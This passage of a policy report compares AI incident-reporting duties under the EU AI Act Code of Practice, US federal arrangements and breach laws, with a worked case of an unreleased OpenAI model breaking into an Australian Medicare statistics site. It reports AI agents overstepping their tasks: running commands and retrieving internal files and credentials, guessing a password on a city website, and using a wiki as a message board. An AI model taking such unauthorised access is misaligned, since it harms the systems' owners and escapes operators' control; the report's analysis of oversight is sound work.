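The developer must approve its safety framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework defines "systemic risk tiers", which are much like capability thresholds. For each risk with such tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Officials therefore receive a forecast, which is the earliest of the possible triggers for a notice, though the developer may express it as a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

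The other document is a Safety and Security Model Report, due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. It must include:

- a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail;
- all test results relevant to understanding those risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
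- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

The developer can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. A US company whose weapons tests involved classified information might therefore have to leave out the most important results.

If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the argument that the risks are acceptable, but need not include the full test results. Officials could therefore receive the developer's conclusion at release and most of the evidence for it three weeks later.

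After release, the developer must update the report if something such as a new capability or a near miss materially undermines the report's argument. It must send the update within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the duties described here, so it must comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a higher number in August 2025, so anyone relying on a company's signature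 should check the current list.

Many signatories will never file a Model Report, because they do not build advanced enough models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk.

Meta declined to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Act itself still requires Meta to send Article 52 notices, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores these duties. But Meta has not accepted the Code's deadlines for a framework, a Model Report or an incident report. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance through other means. It can sign at any time.

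### Serious incidents

Article 55 of the Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not specify a number of days, but the Code sets limits that depend on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due |
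|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These limits also apply if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. The time limit runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that traces a death to its model three months later still has ten days to report it. To make such delays less likely, signatories must look for incidents in other sources, such as police and media reports, and tell users how to report them.

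The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and any recommendations for officials. The root cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, whereas in California updates are optional. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the risk.

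It is less clear which events must be reported. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity breaches but covers the other three rows of the table. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. If an intruder copied a model's weights and nobody had yet used them, a developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred. But the Code expressly includes such thefts, so a signatory that did not report one would miss a deadline it had accepted. California's law would not require a report of the same theft until someone was hurt.

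Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting an incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required developers to report the Hugging Face attack but might not require them to report future incidents.

Neither US state would require a report about the agent that guessed a password on a city government's website, but the EU might if the city were there. If the break-in counted as a "serious" breach, the developer would have five days to report it. Even if it didn't, the developer might have to report within 15 days if the files contained personal data, because EU data protection rules protect a fundamental right. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, so not having released the model yet would not by itself exempt the developer.

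Article 73 separately requires reports to national authorities about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover reports under Article 55.

### What the Commission has issued since August 2026

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for Article 55 reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Most of what it has issued since then concerns monitoring and complaints, and does not settle what makes an incident serious.

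On 3 August, the AI Office published an account of a July meeting with the Code's signatories. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office explained that developers can analyse how people use a released model as part of their monitoring, and that the results feed into their risk assessments. This could help developers find incidents that pre-release tests would miss.

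The AI Office has also opened channels for reports about developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knew that an employer had hidden an incident could use the insider channel. Members of the public can use a general complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so they could not use it to complain that a developer had failed to report an incident.

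The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

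The Commission has shared little about the reports it receives. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), a spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a German wiki as their own message board. He declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a deadline.

### One model from training to an incident

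Suppose the developer of the biology model in the earlier example has signed the Code, and the model is its first above 10²⁵ operations. It commits the computing power on 1 December 2026, finishes training on 26 February 2027, decides on 15 March that the model needs stronger safeguards, and releases it in the EU on 20 April. On 7 June, Belgian police tell the developer that a man who died on 20 May while making a toxin had followed the model's instructions. On 30 July, the developer approves a revised Model Report and introduces new safeguards, which resolve the incident.

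| Document | Latest date | Recipient | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will meet the condition for systemic risk | 15 December 2026 | Commission | Article 52 |
| Safety framework, approved by 12 January | 19 January 2027 | AI Office | Code |
| Model Report | 20 April | AI Office | Code |
| Initial incident report | 17 June | AI Office and, if applicable, national authorities | Code |
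| Intermediate incident report | 15 July | Same | Code |
| Revised Model Report | 6 August | AI Office | Code |
| Final incident report | 28 September | Same as the initial report | Code |

By the end of training, the Commission should have had the first notice for ten weeks. The decision on 15 March does not trigger a separate notice. The AI Office might not learn about it until the Model Report arrives on 20 April, or until May if the developer uses the extra 15 business days.

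If the developer had not signed the Code, it would have to file only two of the documents in the table: the Article 52 notice, by the same date, and the incident report, "without undue delay". It would still have to show how it was managing the model's risks, but not on the Code's schedule.

### Compared with the companies' clauses

Under Article 52, whether a developer must file a notice depends on the computing power used in training, whereas the companies' clauses leave it to the developer's judgement. Google DeepMind, for example, could not avoid filing by concluding that its safeguards are adequate. But a threshold based on computing power also covers harmless models, and it will cover more of them as training runs grow. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years.

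The Model Report contains much of what the notice omits, including the kind of findings that the companies promised only loosely in their own clauses. A signatory of the Code "will provide" test results, methods and samples to the AI Office by a fixed date. Google has therefore accepted a firmer duty to the AI Office than it accepts towards any government in its own framework. OpenAI and xAI, for which the Future of Life Institute found no notification promise in 2025, have accepted the same duty.

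Anthropic's old clause would still have produced an earlier warning in this example. It also covered models that the company never released, whereas the deadline for a Model Report depends on release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk, but if they then keep the model in-house, the Code sets no deadline for sending its test results.

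The old clause also committed the developer to notifying US officials, who have no right to a copy of what a developer files with the EU. A signatory could close both gaps by promising to send a named US agency the test results for its Model Report as soon as the signatory decides that a model needs stronger safeguards. It has to write up those results anyway for any model it plans to release in the EU.

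## Choosing whom to tell

A developer that wants to warn the US government about a dangerous model has no obvious office to contact. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, but it is small and cannot compel anyone to report. Security agencies know more than CAISI about who might misuse a model, but usually less about how to test one. In October 2026, a new White House body told developers that reporting incidents was "not optional", but it cited no law and named no penalty.

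### Federal arrangements in 2026

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. These voluntary agreements let officials test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. But they cover models intended for public release, so CAISI may never see a model that a company uses only internally. Meta and Amazon are not among the five companies.

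In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In the earlier example of a biology model released on 20 April, the full 30 days would have started on 21 March, six days after the developer decided to strengthen its safeguards. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that gave access two days before release would also have met the request.

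The administration finished its framework for these tests by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. If another company said it had kept a promise to notify the government by submitting a model for testing, outsiders could not check the claim.

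On September 29, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The one-page accord commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an external audit and a review by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Under the controls CBS lists, bad news goes to auditors and directors but not to a government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says it seems to have no legal force. Its signatories also differ from those of the CAISI agreements, since they include Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft.

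Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the director of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the Force's leaders said in a statement that reporting was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full and notes that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

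The statement is also unclear about who should receive a report. Companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but the Force's leaders did not name an office. They told Anthropic that they expected transparency to "the entities involved and the public". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, accordingly describes a requirement to notify affected parties. To be safe, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

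The demand does not seem to have been a legal duty yet. The Force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). On October 17, Clayton was still discussing mandatory reporting as a possibility (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Ignoring the statement would still be risky for a developer, because Clayton has also said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

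### What followed the October statement

The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael was assigned to design a reporting system. The White House account, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, describes "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Despite the phrase "early warnings", the three named examples are all events that have already happened. A test showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen would fit only under "other issues".

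The next day, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for reporting both to all three agencies.

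This definition is much broader than the one in the California and New York laws. The agent in the earlier example that guessed a password on a city government's website would probably have caused a control incident, although neither state would require a report. But the guidance excludes events caused mainly by an adversary, such as an attacker who feeds an agent malicious instructions. An incident must also involve an action by the agent, so a developer's discovery that its model is skilled in biology would not count.

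On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Congress has not yet made any of these reports compulsory, and Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that bipartisan proposals for incident reporting and other mandatory rules have yet to become law. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, as well as breaches and incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce, so it would cover the advance warnings that the Force's list mostly leaves out.

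### The US federal bodies

CAISI has the most relevant experience, but its position is weak. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money.

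CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, and its agreements with developers could lapse if either side lost interest. The centre's current role, which the Commerce Department assigned in June 2025, covers unclassified evaluations. A notice that raised questions about a particular hostile group would probably have to go on to an agency with access to intelligence.

CISA, which protects civilian networks and infrastructure, has a firmer legal basis because Congress established it by statute in 2018. Its staff can receive classified threat information. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 but lost roughly a third of them over the following year. Its main power to demand reports will probably take effect in early 2027. Under a rule that was in final review on October 1, companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber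 incident, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

The CISA rule applies to the company that suffers the incident. If an intruder stole a large developer's model weights, the developer would probably have to tell CISA within three days, even if nobody had been hurt. But if the developer's AI agent broke into another company, that company would have to report it, and might not know that an AI model was responsible.

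The FBI has more than 35,000 employees, extensive access to intelligence, and a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office, so it is the natural recipient when a developer catches a user planning an attack. It is less suitable for a test result that involves no suspect, and a company may hesitate to tell criminal investigators that its own AI agent broke into a computer system. The Justice Department's new task force intends to organise civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, including cases against companies that break the law, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

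The Energy Department's nuclear security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have the rarest expertise. Only people with access to classified weapon designs can fully judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is accurate, and a commercial developer cannot legally hold those designs. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has already helped Anthropic build a filter that separates harmful questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The laboratories also study biological threats. Because contractors run the laboratories, a notice should go to the NNSA, which can assign them the work, though it has no general power to require reports from AI developers.

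The Super Intelligence Force is closest to the president, and its chair oversees the intelligence agencies. But for now it is a committee of officials with other full-time jobs, and its reporting system is still being built. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House established the group for 120 days. Counted from the first meeting, that period ends around February 12, 2027, so a developer whose clause names only the Force might soon be sending notices to a body that no longer exists.

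Putting Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of the reporting system could also discourage some companies from reporting. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. Anthropic might not want to send Michael its least flattering findings.

### State, European and British offices

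The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a legal right to incident reports, but its main work is preparing for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. It also houses a cybersecurity centre that exchanges threat information with federal agencies. The centre would help it more with a hacking incident than with a model's biology skills. In its best-known decision on AI so far, Cal OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not require a report. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 California published recommendations for closing what it called a federal oversight "gap", including ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

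New York's new office, DIGIT, has no experience with AI incident reports yet, but its parent, the Department of Financial Services, already receives notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours. Fees from large developers may also make DIGIT's budget steadier than CAISI's. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies a weakness that both states' offices share. State laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developers must keep.

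The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of all these bodies, because developers must report to it and the Commission can fine those that don't. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, who also handle many matters besides dangerous models. The EU has no intelligence service, so the office depends on member states for classified information.

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mainly does technical testing. It tests models before release, with developers' consent, and works with Britain's security agencies. Its budget is about $80 million, if the Associated Press comparison is right. It has no statutory power to require notification or stop a release.

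| Body | Can it require reports? | Resources | Classified threat information | Experience with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | $10 million a year | Mostly through other agencies | More than 40 model assessments by May 2026 |
| CISA | Cyber incidents only, probably from early 2027 | About 3,400 staff before the cuts of 2025 | Yes | Helped write the October guidance |
| FBI | No general power over AI developers | More than 35,000 staff | Yes | Member of the Justice Department's AI task force |
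| Energy Department laboratories | No | Large scientific staff, mostly on other work | Yes, including weapon designs | Work on a filter for nuclear questions |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demands them, with no stated penalty | Senior officials with other jobs | Yes, through its chair | Received Anthropic's October disclosure |
| Cal OES | Yes, for critical safety incidents | AI staffing unclear | Some, through federal partners | Judged the Hugging Face attack not reportable |
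| DIGIT | Yes, from January 2027 | Fees from large developers | Unclear | None with incident reports yet |
| AI Office | Yes | More than 125 staff | Through member states | Received an incident report from OpenAI |
| UK AISI | No | About $80 million a year | Through British agencies | Tests models before release |

### A tester, a security agency or a regulator

A technical tester can establish whether a warning is right. If a developer reports that its model improves novices' plans for making a pathogen, CAISI or UK AISI can repeat the test, try other prompts and examine the safeguards. Neither can order the developer to act on the result, but this lack of authority may make developers more candid, as it does for the pilots who report to NASA.

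Security agencies can connect a capability to people who might use it. A model's ability to find flaws in power station control software is a more urgent concern if officials know that a hostile state is already attacking that software. Intelligence agencies have sought a larger part in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The drawback is that some of these agencies also conduct espionage. The NSA, for example, might want to use a newly discovered software flaw to get into foreign networks, while CISA would want the manufacturer to fix it. Secrecy would make it hard for the developer to learn which agency had prevailed.

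A regulator can insist on answers when a developer's account is incomplete, and can compare notices from different companies. But its questions may lead to a penalty, so companies have a reason to involve lawyers early and to write no more than the law requires.

A government can split these jobs between offices. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that CAISI lead the development of mandatory reviews and that a permanent office in the Commerce Department enforce them, CNA reported. Until a system like this exists, CAISI is the best first recipient for a developer's advance warning, with a copy to the security agency that knows the particular threat. CAISI has tested more frontier models than any other US civilian office, but its shortage of money is a reason to include the security agency.

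Incident reports should go out in a different order. When an AI agent has broken into a company's network, the developer should first tell the victim and CISA, because they can close the breach. When a user appears to be planning violence, the developer should first tell the FBI or the local police. CAISI can study the model's behaviour once the immediate danger is over.

### More than one government

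A developer in San Francisco whose model will be available in London and Brussels has reasons to warn three governments. The 2024 Seoul commitments mention a company's home government. But a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and a foreign government may be better equipped to understand the warning.

In September 2026, US officials reportedly asked developers to submit models for American testing before giving them to UK AISI. This order is reasonable in some ways, since the home government may need to protect classified findings and can resolve a security problem before the developer shares the model more widely. But it leaves the second institute less time before release. If the biology model reached CAISI on 21 March and CAISI needed three weeks, UK AISI would have nine days left before the release on 20 April, although its budget is about eight times CAISI's. If both institutes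 started on 21 March, each could use the full 30 days and they could compare results.

A request about model access need not delay a written warning. A developer could notify both institutes on the same day, give CAISI the model first, and tell UK AISI when to expect it. It should settle these arrangements before a crisis, because a US agency could classify a finding and so prevent its own results from reaching the UK or the EU. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, regardless of the order in which the institutes work.

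Notices sent to different recipients can become inconsistent as test results change. A developer can reduce confusion by giving each notice the same reference number and a list of the other recipients. An official in Sacramento without permission to read the full test results would still know whom to ask if the notice showed that CAISI had them.

### When "a relevant entity" cannot use the notice

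Suppose a developer had promised, as Anthropic once did, to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity". On 15 March 2027 it decides that its biology model needs stronger safeguards, and sends a two-page notice that day to one of the following:

- CISA, whose duty officer can assess a network intrusion but has no virologist to ask.
- An FBI field office, which finds no suspect and no crime, and files the notice.
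- The federal personnel office, because its director helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force.
- CAISI, where the right specialist has left and nobody has authority to start a test.

In each case, the developer could claim it had kept its promise. The first three offices might forward the notice, but an official who does not understand it may not see that it is urgent, and may doubt whether a company's confidential test results can go to another agency. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a US clearing house to solve this problem. Michael's reporting system could do the same if it covers capabilities as well as breaches.

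A drafter can avoid most of these failures by specifying the recipient's function as well as its name. The government's testing centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A better clause might read: "We will notify the director of CAISI, or of any body that takes over its testing of frontier models. On the same day we will send a copy to CISA for cyber findings, to the NNSA for nuclear findings, and to the FBI for chemical and biological findings. If CAISI does not acknowledge the notice within two working days, we will send it to the Director of National Intelligence."

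The last sentence covers the case where an office is vacant, which was a real possibility at CAISI in 2026. The copies create some risk of leaks, so the first notice could describe the type of danger and leave out details that someone could use to cause harm. The developer should also agree on a named contact and a secure channel with each agency before it has anything to report.

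## Setting the deadline

The event that starts a deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. In 2026, OpenAI told Australia about a break-in by one of its AI agents 83 days after it happened. Under a 72-hour limit, the notice would have been almost four weeks late if the limit ran from the day OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in, but it could have been on time if the limit ran from the day the company finished checking the facts.

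### What starts the clock

Reporting rules mostly use one of five starting events:

- Occurrence, when the event happens. Outsiders can often establish this date, but the deadline may pass before anyone knows there is something to report.
- Awareness or discovery, when the organisation learns of the event. The rule then has to settle whose knowledge counts and how sure they must be.
- Reasonable belief, when the organisation has facts that would lead a sensible person to think the event has happened. This comes before proof, and a regulator can later judge it from the organisation's records.
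- Confirmation, when the organisation finishes investigating and concludes that the event happened. The report should be more accurate, but the organisation controls how long it investigates.
- A finding of materiality, when the organisation decides that the event is important enough to report. This adds a second judgement, which can also take time.

It is especially hard to tell when an AI company became aware of an incident, because software does much of the searching. OpenAI found the Australian break-in during a review of 50 petabytes of data in which AI flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. If software flags a log on Monday and an engineer first reads it on Friday, the deadline in a clause that refers only to "awareness" could run from either day. Counting from every flag would set deadlines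 for many false alarms. A drafter could instead require staff to read each flag within two days, and count from when they read it.

### Cyber and data breach rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The limit applies "where feasible", and an organisation that misses it must explain why. European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. Once aware, the organisation can send the details in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so anyone copying GDPR should check which version is in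 force.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers the cybersecurity of energy, transport, health and other important services, divides the report into stages. Once an organisation becomes aware of a significant incident, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due a month after that notification. The early warning can be very short, but it must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. An incident can count as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it has not done so.

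The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counts its deadline from a much later point. A listed company must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company could gain time by putting off this decision, so the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The US attorney general can postpone a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

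CISA's pending rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 would give organisations 72 hours to report a cyber incident, counted from when they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed a statutory deadline for the final rule in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), which quotes an estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing the rule on November 11. According to National Law Review, an organisation that reports to another federal agency may not have to report to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement to share information.

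Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), US health organisations must notify patients of a breach as soon as they reasonably can, and no later than 60 days after discovery. The same deadline applies to notifying the government if the breach affects at least 500 people, but organisations can report smaller breaches to the government after the end of the year. HIPAA has the strictest definition of discovery among these rules. The 60 days start on the first day the organisation would have known about the breach if it had exercised reasonable diligence, so it cannot gain time by ignoring its own logs.

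Like the CISA rule, the other rules generally require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, not a developer whose AI agent caused it.

### The Medicare portal

An unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of the site, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

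OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review of past training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), whose timeline comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that critics have faulted the company for not raising the incident at that meeting.

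OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. (Counts of 84 days combine the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the e-mail.) It used an address that the agency keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

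OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell Australia. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying the authorities was at their discretion. The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had covered the event and required OpenAI to report it. It uses 12 August as the date of discovery, awareness, reasonable belief and any finding of materiality. If OpenAI knew earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier too.

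| Rule | Clock | Report due | E-mail of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | 24 hours from awareness | 13 August | 28 days late |
| NIS2, notification | 72 hours from awareness | 15 August | 26 days late |
| NIS2, final report | One month from the notification | 15 September | Not a final report |
| GDPR | 72 hours from awareness | 15 August | 26 days late |
| CIRCIA (not in force) | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 August | 26 days late |
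| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 15 August | 26 days late |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 17 August | 24 days late |
| SEC | Four business days from a finding of materiality | 18 August | 23 days late |
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 14 days late |
| HIPAA | 60 days from discovery, at the latest | 11 October | 31 days before the limit |

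Every initial deadline except HIPAA's would have passed before Altman met Marles. A different starting event would have reversed some of these results. If OpenAI had decided only on 9 September that the incident was material, the SEC's limit would have run until 15 September, and the company would have been on time unless the SEC found that it had delayed the decision unreasonably. HIPAA's limit could have expired as early as 18 August if reasonable diligence would have revealed the break-in on the day it happened. A 72-hour limit starting at the break-in would have expired on 22 June, seven weeks before the security team's record, so OpenAI could have met it only with better monitoring.

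None of these deadlines would have ensured that anyone read OpenAI's e-mail promptly. Services Australia's security staff first saw it at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the message. A clause with a 24-hour deadline should therefore also require the developer to notify a contact who is on duty and keep trying until someone acknowledges the notice.

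### Whether short deadlines bring earlier or worse reports

Most evidence on notification deadlines comes from data breaches, and it does not isolate the effect of the deadline. Redscan, a security company, examined 182 breach reports handled by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, in the year before GDPR took effect. Organisations reported breaches an average of 21 days after finding them, yet more than nine in ten reports lacked important information, such as the effects of the breach. Either three weeks was not enough time to produce complete reports, or organisations did not use the time well.

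In the first year of GDPR, the ICO received about 14,000 breach reports, up from about 3,300 the year before. Only about 17.5% of the cases it closed required the organisation to take action. In the early months, about a third of the organisations that called its breach line decided after talking to staff that they didn't need to report. Much of the increase occurred because GDPR made reporting compulsory for nearly everyone, and the threat of large fines probably added to it. Even so, a strict duty seems to bring in many reports that the recipient must sort through and set aside.

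After the SEC's rule took effect in December 2023, several American companies also reported out of caution, disclosing incidents as material before deciding whether the incidents were. In May 2024, SEC official Erik Gerding asked companies to use a different part of the form for such cases, because investors might otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones. The early filings reached the public sooner than the rule required, but some gave investors little information.

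The Medicare case suggests that a delay does not always make a notice more accurate. OpenAI's e-mail, sent four weeks after its security team had documented the incident, reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system). By late September, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia would have wanted to change any exposed credentials at once. After changing its procedures, OpenAI alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

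This evidence favours an early notice followed by updates, as under NIS2. The recipient learns of the problem in time to close the breach and does not have to rely on the first account. Over-reporting would be less of a problem than for the ICO, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. But a review as large as OpenAI's, which covered billions of runs, could turn up many trivial events. A drafter could reserve the 24-hour notice for events that affect someone outside the company and put the rest in a monthly summary.

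### Singapore's request and OpenAI's answer

On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies for full information "in real time" when something goes wrong. He cited the Australian case and described the talks as "a work in progress", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026).

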